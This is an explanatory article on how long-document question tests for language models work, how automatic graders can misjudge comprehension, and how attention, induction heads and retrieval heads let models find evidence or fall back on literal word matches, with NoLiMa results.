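# How language models answer long-document questions from surface cues, and how automatic grading can misjudge comprehension

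## What a long-document question test consists of

A long-document question test measures how well a language model, a program trained to predict text piece by piece, answers questions about a text as long as a novel, an annual report or a year of chat messages. Testers give the model the document and a question, and a second program compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer. The score is the share of answers the program marks correct. Researchers often report such scores as if they were the ability itself, a habit that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes across language-model testing.

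In a long document, a model can often find a plausible answer without using the passage that settles the question, for example by locating a sentence that repeats the question's words. The grading program may then accept that answer, since it usually has only a short stored answer to compare it with. A person could catch a wrong answer by reading the document, but few people will read 300 pages to check one grade.

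### The five parts of an item

A test consists of many items, often several hundred. Each item has a document, a question, a reference answer, the model's answer and a grader. The following invented example shows how these parts fit together.

The document is a 300-page report by a regional transport authority, and the question is "What was the total cost of the Harwick tunnel?" The sentence "The total cost of the Harwick tunnel was £412 million" appears on page 41, in the third chapter. In a note on legal claims on page 263, the authority reports that it has since settled with the builder, withdraws the figure in the third chapter, and puts final spending on the river crossing at £438 million. The person who wrote the question knew both pages, so the reference answer (the stored correct answer) is "£438 million". Both pages belong to the evidence passage, meaning the parts of the document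 that establish the correct answer, because page 263 gives the final cost and page 41 shows which figure it replaces.

The sentence on page 41 is a literal match because it repeats nearly every word of the question, while the note on page 263 doesn't contain "total cost", "Harwick" or "tunnel". Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes, picks up repeated words easily, and a model that relies only on the match answers "£412 million". This answer looks right to anyone who checks page 41, because the figure is there and concerns the right tunnel.

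The grader then compares the model's answer with the reference answer. It may be a few lines of code that test whether two strings are identical, a formula that scores how many words they share, or a grading model, which is a language model that decides whether an answer is correct. *DocScope* (2026), by Feng, Zhou and colleagues, tests models on long PDF files and uses a grading model to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. Any of these graders should reject "£412 million" here. But if the reference answer is wrong, the grader can reject a correct answer. If the item's writer had stopped at page 41, the reference answer would be "£412 million", and the test would penalise a model that took the note into account.

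In *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering*, Tong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write the model's part of the test as a function, (â, Ŝ) = F(q, D; B). The system F takes a question q and a set of documents D, under a budget B that limits context, computation and tool use. It returns an answer â and, in some tests, a set of sources Ŝ. The function does not include the reference answer or the grader, and the model has no access to either.

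### Tokens, context windows and the needle test

Models read text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and testers measure a document's length in tokens. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, use a figure of about 1.33 tokens per English word, though this varies with the text and the program that splits it. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At these rates, the transport report is about 120,000 tokens, or 90,000 words.

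The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far and the response as well as the document, including any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The company's current models have windows of a million tokens, enough for *War and Peace*, which Belcak and colleagues estimate at about 753,000. Some openly downloadable models have 256,000-token windows, just large enough for *Great Expectations*.

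The transport report fits into any of these. When a document does not fit, testers can cut it, at the risk of losing the evidence passage, or they can let the system select pages and show the model only those. Tong and colleagues found that about 80% of the methods they surveyed select in this way, and they warn that a single passage can be relevant without being sufficient. For the tunnel question, a selection step that looks for pages resembling the question will select page 41 but may well leave out page 263, and without that page even careful reading cannot produce the right answer. The score in such a test therefore measures the whole system, not just the model.

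A model may fail to use parts of a document even when the whole document fits in its context window. The needle test, set out in *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), is a simple check for this. The tester inserts a random fact, the needle, into a long unrelated text, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this with the fact at different depths and with texts of different lengths.

*LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (Machlab, 2024) describes a later version of the test, which used essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler. One needle stated that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the question asked what the best thing to do in San Francisco is. Most of the models were tested on every combination of 35 text lengths and 35 needle positions, for 1,225 trials per needle. A grading model then scored each answer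 from 1 to 5 on how well it agreed with the needle.

Machlab worded the questions to make extracting the fact nearly trivial, which is reasonable for testing whether a model can reach a given position in its window at all. Unlike in the tunnel item, the question and the needle therefore share most of their words, and no other passage could be mistaken for the needle.

### What comprehension means here

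Comprehension here means answering correctly because of the content of the relevant parts of the document, and continuing to do so when wording, position and surrounding text change. Both parts of this definition can be tested on the tunnel item. If someone edits page 263 so that the final figure reads £451 million, the model's answer should change to £451 million. If someone instead rewords the question to ask for the final bill for the river crossing, moves the legal note to page 12, or adds fifty pages about a different tunnel, the answer should stay at £438 million.

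Other definitions are stricter. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, quote a 2013 definition: a machine comprehends a passage if it can acceptably answer any question about it that most native speakers could answer. They also borrow three levels from the psychology of reading. The surface structure is the text's words and syntax. The textbase is its propositions and the local links between them. The situation model is a coherent picture of everything the text describes, often tied to background knowledge. A reader can match the words "Harwick tunnel" using only the surface structure, but has to connect two propositions 222 pages apart to see that the note on page 263 cancels the sentence on page 41.

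Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that test makers look for questions that seem difficult when they should first specify what a reader ought to know after reading. For stories, they propose asking where things are, when events happen, what causes them and what motivates the characters. The working definition above does not meet this objection, because it concerns only the parts of a document that bear on a given question. A model could satisfy it on the tunnel item and understand nothing else in the report. How much of the document a test covers therefore depends on which questions it includes.

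Nobody can observe comprehension directly, whichever definition one uses. Testers see only the input and output text, and the word "because" in the definition refers to something in between. Kearns calls such a quantity a construct, a term from social science. Unlike a person's height, which can be measured, a trait such as openness can only be inferred from answers to many questions, each with its own errors. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tests of language models. In its scheme, a task and a metric stand in for a phenomenon and support a claim about it, and construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for that claim. Here the phenomenon is comprehension, the task is answering the questions, the metric is the share of answers accepted, and the claim is that the model understands long reports. According to Sugawara and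 colleagues, looking inside the model does not remove the difficulty, because explaining its internals does not establish what the questions measure.

Examiners make the same inference about people, and they are usually right because they know how people go wrong. Someone who works through the transport report and answers "£438 million" has almost certainly read page 263. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. If it doesn't, a correct answer that would be good evidence of a person's comprehension may be poor evidence of the model's.

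### Four outcomes behind one mark

When a model answers the tunnel question, four outcomes need separating.

The model may give the right answer from the evidence: it connects the two pages, answers "£438 million", and the grader accepts.

The model may also give the right answer by another route. Perhaps newspapers covered the settlement and the figure was in the model's training data. Perhaps the model tends to pick the last large sum in a document, or the test is multiple choice and it guessed. The grader is right to accept "£438 million", but the mark is not evidence of comprehension. Yan, in *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, draws a related distinction between a correct answer and a faithful one, which relies only on the document. The difference is visible when, say, a contract defines a term unusually and the model gives the usual definition. On the tunnel item, the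 correct answer and the faithful one are the same figure, so the answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

A wrong answer marked wrong is the ordinary failure. The model answers "£412 million" and the grader rejects it.

Finally, a grader can mark a wrong answer as correct. Suppose the model writes, "The tunnel cost £412 million; the £438 million on page 263 was for a separate river crossing." A grader that searches the response for the string "£438 million" will find it and accept the answer, even though the answer gets the cost wrong and misreads the note.

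Right answers reached without relying on the evidence and wrong answers marked right both make the score overstate comprehension. Correct answers marked wrong lower the score, as when a strict string comparison rejects "£438m" because the reference answer is "£438 million". In an invented test of 100 items, the model answers 59 correctly from the evidence, but the grader rejects 4 of those answers. The model answers another 12 correctly without relying on the evidence, and the grader accepts them all. The other 29 answers are wrong, but the grader accepts 5. The score is 55 + 12 + 5 = 72, while the model answered 59 items correctly from the evidence. Because the errors partly offset each other, even a bad grader can produce a score close to the number of items the model answered correctly from the evidence.

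Some newer tests ask for evidence to try to tell whether a model reached a right answer by understanding the document or by using surface cues. Feng and colleagues require the model to name the pages, regions and facts behind its answer, and they treat the output as unverifiable if there is a break anywhere in that chain, even if the answer is correct. *CiteVQA* (2026) has a measure that gives credit only when both the answer and the cited evidence are right. Asking for evidence helps, but a model can still find a page by matching words and then cite it, and a model that used the right page can cite it badly.

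### The tests in use in 2026

Needle tests have grown along with context windows. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports needle tests at 256,000 and one million tokens, using tasks from the RULER collection. RULER has thirteen tasks, including eight needle variants and others that ask the model to track the value of a variable or extract the most frequent words. Graders for such tests can be simple because the test makers planted the answers themselves. Belcak and colleagues, for example, scored RULER by the share of the required answers that the model recovered. A related test, Counting-Stars, scatters 32 marked numbers through a long text, and in one version some counts are wrong at first and corrected later. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish needle tests that a model can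 pass by matching strings from those that require it to match meanings.

Questions on books and reports are closer to ordinary use, and their grading varies more. NarrativeQA is an older test on novels and film scripts. Annotators wrote its questions from plot summaries without seeing the full texts, and graders score answers by word overlap with two reference answers. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to about two million words. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes each item as having four options, a correct answer and marked evidence, with accuracy as the score. With multiple choice, the grader doesn't have to judge wording, but a model that guesses at random will be right about a quarter of the time. AA-LCR asks 100 questions about sets of company reports, legal papers and similar documents, with about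 100,000 tokens per set. Its makers chose questions whose answers the model cannot simply copy from the text.

Exact matching was for years the usual way to grade language-model tests of all kinds. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests from conferences held between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while 17.1% used grading models. Grading models are now common for free-form answers about long documents. Under the protocol that *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) follows, a grading model marks short answers, such as names and numbers, yes or no depending on whether they match the reference.

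Tests on long conversations replace the report with a record of messages and ask about something that came up earlier. LongBench v2 includes 39 such multiple-choice questions. LongMemEval tests memory over chat histories of up to 1.5 million tokens and takes free answers. Liu and colleagues list its grading as a mixture of automatic measures and a grading model. Chat histories can easily contain outdated statements. For example, a user may give one address in March and another in June, and a question about where the user lives will match both messages equally well.

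## How attention finds matching words in a long text

The tunnel question comes at the end of about 120,000 tokens, and the model has to connect it to two pages in that text. It does this through attention, which scores every earlier token against the one the model is processing. Page 41 repeats the question's words but page 263 does not, so the two pages can get very different scores. The report's length affects how much that difference matters.

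### Queries, keys and shares

A language model represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters (numbers learned in training), has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

An attention head computes a key and a value for every token it has read, and a query for the current token. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products, which gives one score per earlier token. A high score means the key matches the query, and the head passes on that token's value. Training determines how a head computes its queries and keys, so different heads can give high scores to different tokens, such as earlier copies of the current word, the word just before it, or an opening bracket.

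The head then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, using a function called softmax. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence as

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))

Here s* is the score of the evidence, s_j is the score of another token j, and the sum runs over all the other tokens. The function exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s, so each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7. The head's output is the average of all the values, weighted by their shares.

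To illustrate this formula's effect in a long text, we can treat the evidence as a single token and give every unrelated token a score of 0, and therefore a weight of 1.

| Score of the evidence | Other tokens | Share of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (wording matches) | 999 at score 0 | 0.96 |
| 10 (wording matches) | 31,999 at score 0 | 0.41 |
| 6 (wording does not match) | 999 at score 0 | 0.29 |
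| 6 (wording does not match) | 31,999 at score 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 (wording matches) | 1,000 at score 0 and 3 rivals at 9.5 | 0.35 |

At a score of 10, the evidence has a weight of about 22,026, which is far more than the combined weight of 999 unrelated tokens but less than that of 31,999. Poorly matched evidence with a score of 6 has a weight of only about 403, roughly 55 times less, and gets almost no attention in the longer text. The last row adds hardly any text, but each rival has a weight of about 13,360, so three of them take as much attention from the evidence as 40,000 unrelated tokens would.

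To keep a share of 0.96 in a text 32 times as long, the evidence needs a score higher by the natural logarithm of 32, or about 3.5 points. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that, in the worst case, the gap between the evidence's score and the others has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. It also proves that if a fixed fraction of all tokens score close to the evidence, the evidence's share shrinks towards zero as the text grows, even when the evidence has the highest score. Having the model write more text before it answers helps only if one of the new tokens attends to the evidence.

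Real heads also give much of their attention to tokens irrelevant to the answer. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when it finds no match. Most of it goes to a "sink", often the first token of the text, whose value changes the output very little. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded every head of Mistral-7B on 100 stretches of 2,048 tokens from four novels and found that 60% of all attention went to sinks. About half of the rest went to the nearest 64 tokens, and 18% of the total went to content further back. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink that takes half of the attention does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because many more tokens share the rest.

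Liu tested whether the evidence's share of attention predicts correct answers in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The texts contained statements like "The secret code of the river is 4821". In each model, Liu measured the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short text. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

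Most of the relationship between the share and the loss comes from texts in which another statement contradicted the evidence. Without such a conflict, the losses were small and the share explained at most 10% of them. Neutral filler barely affected Qwen2.5-1.5B even at 32,000 tokens, so either its heads separate evidence from unrelated text by more than ten points or considerable dilution does it little harm. The result is also only a correlation, because Liu measured the share and the loss in the same run without altering either.

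### Induction heads and the length of the match

Researchers have worked out in detail how some attention heads find repeated text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that complete a pattern. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A occurs again, these heads make B more likely as the next token.

Finding matching words takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the next one. The later one, the induction head, attends to tokens whose predecessor matches the current token. Suppose the model has begun its answer to the tunnel question with "The total cost of the Harwick tunnel was". On page 41 the same words come just before "£412 million". The first token of that figure carries the information that "was" preceded it, so the induction head attends there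 and raises the probability of writing "£412 million", whether or not the figure is still valid.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. Phrases memorised in training don't help predict random tokens, so a head that predicts the repetition must be using the earlier text in the sequence. They also argue that in larger models the same heads make looser matches, such as between a word and its translation. Their evidence that induction heads account for most of a model's learning from context was causal for small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational for large models.

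*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later supplied causal evidence for somewhat bigger models, using synthetic sequences. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance-level prediction. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference. The largest model evidently had some other way to use the context, so these results may not carry over to models hundreds of times its size.

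A single repeated token is weak evidence of relevance, since a word like "was" appears on every page of a transport report. To measure the effect of longer matches, Oskin divided the attention on the token following a match by the head's average attention to tokens at the same distance. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. Averaged over all the heads of Mistral-7B, the ratio was 1.7 after a one-token match, 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens.

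The effect is far larger in some heads. One head in layer 18 went from about 21 times the average after one matching token to 176 times after two. Of the 107 heads that clearly attended more to one-token matches, 101 attended to longer matches at least 1.5 times as strongly. The answer above opens by restating the question, so it matches a run of eight or more tokens on page 41 and none on page 263.

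However, these heads do more than match phrases. Oskin picked out 16 heads that read from far back and compared them with a rule that always selects the earlier occurrence with the longest matching run of words before it. The heads and the rule selected the same place about half the time. When they differed and the heads were right, the place the heads selected usually had no preceding word in common with the current text, but it tended to come from the same scene or concern the same person. In one case, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", from the phrase "to tell the coach" a little earlier in a scene about a chariot. Oskin switched off no heads, so these observations show where attention goes in one model reading novels, but are weaker evidence of which heads the answers depend on.

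### Retrieval heads

Needle tests gave researchers a way to look for the heads that fetch an answer from far back in a text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, watched every head while a model wrote out a needle. They counted a head as copying a token when the model wrote a token from the needle and the head's largest share of attention fell on that same token in the text. The retrieval score of a head h is then

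score(h) = |g_h| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of those that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this over about 600 trials per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and classed any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads passed, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero.

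In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to 80,000 tokens, needle accuracy was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads switched off and 94.7% with 20 random heads switched off. One needle was the sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park that Machlab also used. Without its retrieval heads, the model still wrote fluent English but recommended the beach or the Golden Gate Bridge. With only some of them switched off, it might mention the park but leave out the sandwich.

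The effect also appears outside needle tests. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B questions about recent news articles, which it could not have seen in training, and scored the answers by word overlap. The score was about 56 with all heads active, 47.5 without the top 50 retrieval heads and 32.3 without the top 100. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed between 54% and 57% when the same heads were removed, as long as the model gave only the answer. So a model can lose much of its ability to look things up in a document and still answer from what it learned in training.

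Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found an even sharper effect with newer models. The needle was a random five-character passphrase, and the method identified 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B. Switching off all 87 cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads changed nothing. A Qwen model showed the same pattern. These results are causal because the experimenter changed only one part of the model and compared the outcome with a control.

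It is less certain which heads count as retrieval heads. Bayram detected heads with a simplified version of the retrieval score and with a stricter one. Only 22% of the heads that either method selected in the Qwen model were selected by both, compared with 47% in OLMo. The experiments show that needle retrieval depends on a small group of heads, but which heads are identified depends partly on the detection method.

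### Why the copy score misses retrieval by meaning

A head's retrieval score rises only when the model writes the token the head is attending to. If the tunnel question were "Did the tunnel cost more than £430 million?", the answer would be "yes". A head that attended to "£438 million" on page 263 and pushed the model towards "yes" would have used the right evidence, as a careful reader does, but its retrieval score would be zero.

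Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, drop the copying requirement. For each head, they sum the attention from the question's tokens to the passages known to contain the evidence, then divide by the number of question tokens. They call the heads with high scores query-focused retrieval heads. The method requires knowing which passages are relevant, but not the answer, and 70 questions from LongMemEval were enough to find the heads.

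In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads on this measure were also among the top 32 by the copy score. Switching off the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Switching off the 32 copying heads had a much smaller effect, even though Wu and colleagues' method had found them using needle tests.

Heads of this kind can find the right passage even when the model fails. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of links between points and asked it to follow a path, which required looking up one link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%. But that link's share of the total attention fell sharply, much as the formula predicts when the total is divided among more tokens.

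Ye and colleagues then used these heads to select the most relevant tokens at each step, and added a constant to those tokens' scores in every head of the model. In the formula, this multiplies each selected token's weight by a fixed factor. On two long-text tests at 128,000 tokens, one of them LongBench v2, the change raised Qwen3-8B's results by up to a relative 25%. This is better evidence than Liu's correlation that a small share of attention can itself cause errors, but because the change altered every head at once, it doesn't show which ones matter.

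Query-focused scoring still measures only where a head attends, and a head can attend to the right text without contributing to the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is the name "Yuki", where the useful clue in the text is "Eiffel Tower". One head puts 0.30 of its attention on the clue, but its output has no bearing on the name. Another puts only 0.08 there, but its output raises the score of "Yuki". A method based on attention would wrongly select the first head.

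Logit-contribution scoring measures the writing directly. A logit is the score a model gives to a candidate for the next token, before it turns those scores into probabilities. For each head and each position in the text, the method calculates

φ = share of attention × (u · Wv)

where v is the value at that position, W is the matrix that converts the head's values into its output, and u is the direction in the model's internal vectors that raises the logit of the correct answer. The dot multiplies the two vectors and sums the result. So φ is the amount by which this head, by reading this position, directly pushes the model towards the right answer.

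The method then adds up φ over the needle and subtracts the average total for other stretches of text of the same length. This removes heads that promote the answer whatever text they attend to, perhaps because the word is common. A head's final score is the average of this difference over all answer tokens in the trials the model got right.

Gema and colleagues tried this on six models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used NoLiMa, a needle test that avoids shared words between question and needle. They disabled heads by replacing each one's query with an average query, so that it no longer responded to the specific question. They scored 800 new trials by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. With no heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

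| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L without the top 5 | ROUGE-L without the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit contribution | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Highest copy score on ordinary needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the top 50 logit-contribution heads also cut the scores of four of the other five models to nearly zero, and Qwen3-32B's score to 0.077.

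The method selects heads that push towards the correct answer, so removing them would make that answer less likely even if they retrieved nothing. To test whether this explained the results, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that contributed just as strongly to the answer, but mainly from text outside the needle. The scores barely changed. The model also retained its general knowledge and could still do simple arithmetic when the top-ranked heads were disabled.

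It is harder to tell how much of this success comes from measuring a head's output. When the researchers kept the comparison between needle and other text but went back to measuring attention alone, Qwen3-8B's score still fell to 0.148. On two models the versions did about equally well, and on Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version did more damage. Measuring output makes the method more reliable across models, though it doesn't improve the results on every model.

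The heads it finds do not specialize in meaning either. Disabling them lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. It also hurt other question answering. Without its top 50 of these heads, Qwen3-8B dropped from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking an object through a story. On MuSiQue the copying heads mattered more in the Gemma and OLMo models, which makes sense if such questions need both kinds of retrieval.

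### Matching by description at a distance

Models therefore have heads that can connect a question with evidence by meaning. But Gema and colleagues selected those heads on texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the illustrative calculation suggests weaker matches will suffer most as the text grows. Oskin tested this on three models.

Each text contained a seven-digit code attached to a target word and three codes in the same format attached to other words. The question either used the target word or described the thing without sharing any content word with the passage, as "the pet" might stand for "the cat". Both versions were about the same items, and the models attended to the full text. Distances are measured backwards from the question.

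| Model | Description, 1,000 tokens back | Description, far back | Exact word, far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 7% at 32,000 | 89% at 32,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 9% at 128,000 | 94% at 128,000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 0% at 128,000 | 94% at 128,000 |

The description figures come from prompts that included a worked example. Without one, the two smaller models scored slightly higher far back in the text, at 11% and 16%. The 70B model performed well over the longest distance, scoring 75% at 20,000 tokens, compared with 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. The far-back results for the Llama models are at 128,000 tokens, so it is unclear at what distance beyond 20,000 tokens the 70B model fails.

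For models like these, a page's position in the transport report would therefore matter less than its wording. If the question follows the document, page 41 is about 104,000 tokens back and page 263 only about 15,000. Page 41 is about seven times as far away, but it may still be easier to find because it repeats the question's words.

Oskin changed the wording and held the items fixed, so the gap between the last two columns is an effect of the wording. The reason for the effect is less clear. Dilution would explain some of it, but even with the right passage moved closer, Mistral-7B read only 1 of 25 codes when the question used the description, compared with 24 of 25 when it used the exact word.

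Asking the model to name the thing first worked much better. Mistral-7B's correct answers rose from 9 of 81 to 56, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13 to 61. Once the model has written "cat", that word is part of the text it is processing, so ordinary literal matching can work.

### How far this carries over to frontier models

Researchers need access to a model's internals to record or disable its heads, so almost all of these measurements come from models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest model Gema and colleagues used has 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues switched off heads in Llama 2 7B, Yi-6B and Mixtral 8×7B. Mixtral, like many large models now, sends each token through only some of its parts. Oskin included Llama-3.1-70B when comparing wordings but not when counting where attention goes.

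The softmax arithmetic applies to any model that uses softmax attention, whatever its size. But the scores that go into it depend on training, so a better-trained model could give "river crossing" nearly the same score as "Harwick tunnel". Llama-3.1-70B's results up to 20,000 tokens suggest that scale helps with this. Some newer models also change the attention mechanism itself, which is why *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* examines Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Sink or dilution figures from Mistral-7B may not hold for such a design.

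The existence of a small set of retrieval heads is probably the finding that generalizes best across models, because researchers have found such a set in every model family they have examined. The specific heads, and how much a model depends on them, vary. Wu and colleagues found that a base model and its fine-tuned versions use nearly the same retrieval heads, while the patterns in different families are almost unrelated.

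Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal answers over those they gave with their retrieval heads disabled. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46.4 to 48.7 on a broad set of long-text tasks. Qwen3-8B gained less than a point, and disabling random heads instead in the training comparison worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how much each model concentrates retrieval in a few heads.

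Frontier models also usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to name the thing that a question only describes. That would help them where Oskin's models failed, but naming the thing doesn't guarantee a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason this way, named the right thing in 66 of 81 trials under ordinary attention but gave the right code in only 43. Nobody outside the developer can measure attention shares in a closed model.

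## What happens when the question and the evidence share no words

The note on page 263 of the transport report never mentions a tunnel. The experiments on attention heads suggest that models connect such a note with the question less reliably as the text gets longer. Testers can also check this on large commercial models, using only the models' answers. In the best-known test of this kind, the needle shares almost no words with the question.

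### How NoLiMa removes the match

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle test in which matching words doesn't help. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The question and the needle share only the word "to", so a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to find the answer, Yuki.

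The Dresden question requires one such link, which the test's makers call a hop. The question of which character has been to the state of Saxony requires two, from the opera house to Dresden and from Dresden to Saxony. Other needles are about diet, such as a sentence saying that Yuki has been vegan for years, which answers the one-hop question "Which character cannot eat fish-based meals?" A two-hop version asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that this dish contains cod.

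Modarressi and colleagues wanted facts that would be easy to use in a short text. They rejected ambiguous places such as Cambridge, which could be in several countries, and avoided names whose spelling reveals the language. They chose the characters' names at random, excluding any that already occurred in the surrounding text. They produced 58 pairs of questions and needles, including versions with the character's name before the landmark and versions with it after.

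The surrounding text came from ten openly licensed books. A model may have memorised such books, so the researchers joined random snippets of fewer than 250 tokens instead of using whole chapters. They also filtered the books in two steps. First, a program listed the 20 words in the books closest in meaning to each question's keyword, and one of the researchers decided which were too similar. They deleted every sentence containing a word judged too similar. Next, they ran the books through Llama 3.3 70B in chunks of about 250 tokens to flag anything that might answer a question by accident. A researcher checked each flagged passage, and they repeated the process until nothing was left to remove.

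Each needle went into five different texts at 26 evenly spaced positions, so the 58 pairs give 7,540 tests for every text length. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right name, so a model could pass by listing several characters, although the instructions ask for the final answer alone.

To show that older tests contain literal matches, Modarressi and colleagues measured the share of each question's words that also appears in the relevant text. The average was 0.07 for NoLiMa, 0.57 for RULER's single-needle tasks and 0.91 for the original needle test. These figures are comparable because the relevant text is the needle in each case.

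The highest figure in their comparison, 0.97, is less informative. It comes from questions about entire books, which the researchers compared with the full text of the book, and almost any ordinary word appears somewhere in a book. In the tunnel example, the sentence on page 41 contains eight of the question's nine words, but the 300-page report would probably contain all nine even without that sentence. When the researchers counted pairs of adjacent words instead, the figure for the book questions dropped to 0.55, well below the original needle test's 0.79. The table shows that needle tests rely on literal matches, but it doesn't show that questions about books do so to the same extent.

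### Base scores, effective length and the results of 2025

A model might fail at 32,000 tokens simply because it doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is. NoLiMa controls for this with a base score, measured on texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. For each question-needle pair, the researchers average the results over the five texts at each length and keep the best of the three averages. The base score is the mean of these best averages over all 58 pairs.

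A model's effective length is the longest tested length at which it scores above 85% of its base score. GPT-4o's base score is 99.3%, so its threshold is 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, which gives it an effective length of 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Stated context window | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 97.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 16,000 |
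| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 87.5% | 61.7% | 29.8% | 4,000 |
| Command R+ | 128,000 | 90.9% | 39.5% | 7.4% | under 1,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 81.7% | 35.5% | 21.6% | 1,000 |

At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score had fallen from 99.3% to 69.7%, which was still one of the best results. In the published version of the paper, 11 of the 13 main models scored less than half their base score at that length, and the exceptions were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the description published with the test's code, the figure is 10 of 12 models. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were added later in an appendix, and GPT-4.1 scored 64.7% at 128,000 tokens. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the numbers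 are now historical.

A model's effective length can vary greatly between tests. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is 2,000 tokens on NoLiMa and 32,000 on RULER. The two tests define effective length slightly differently, since RULER uses the same 85.6% threshold for every model, but this can't account for a sixteenfold gap.

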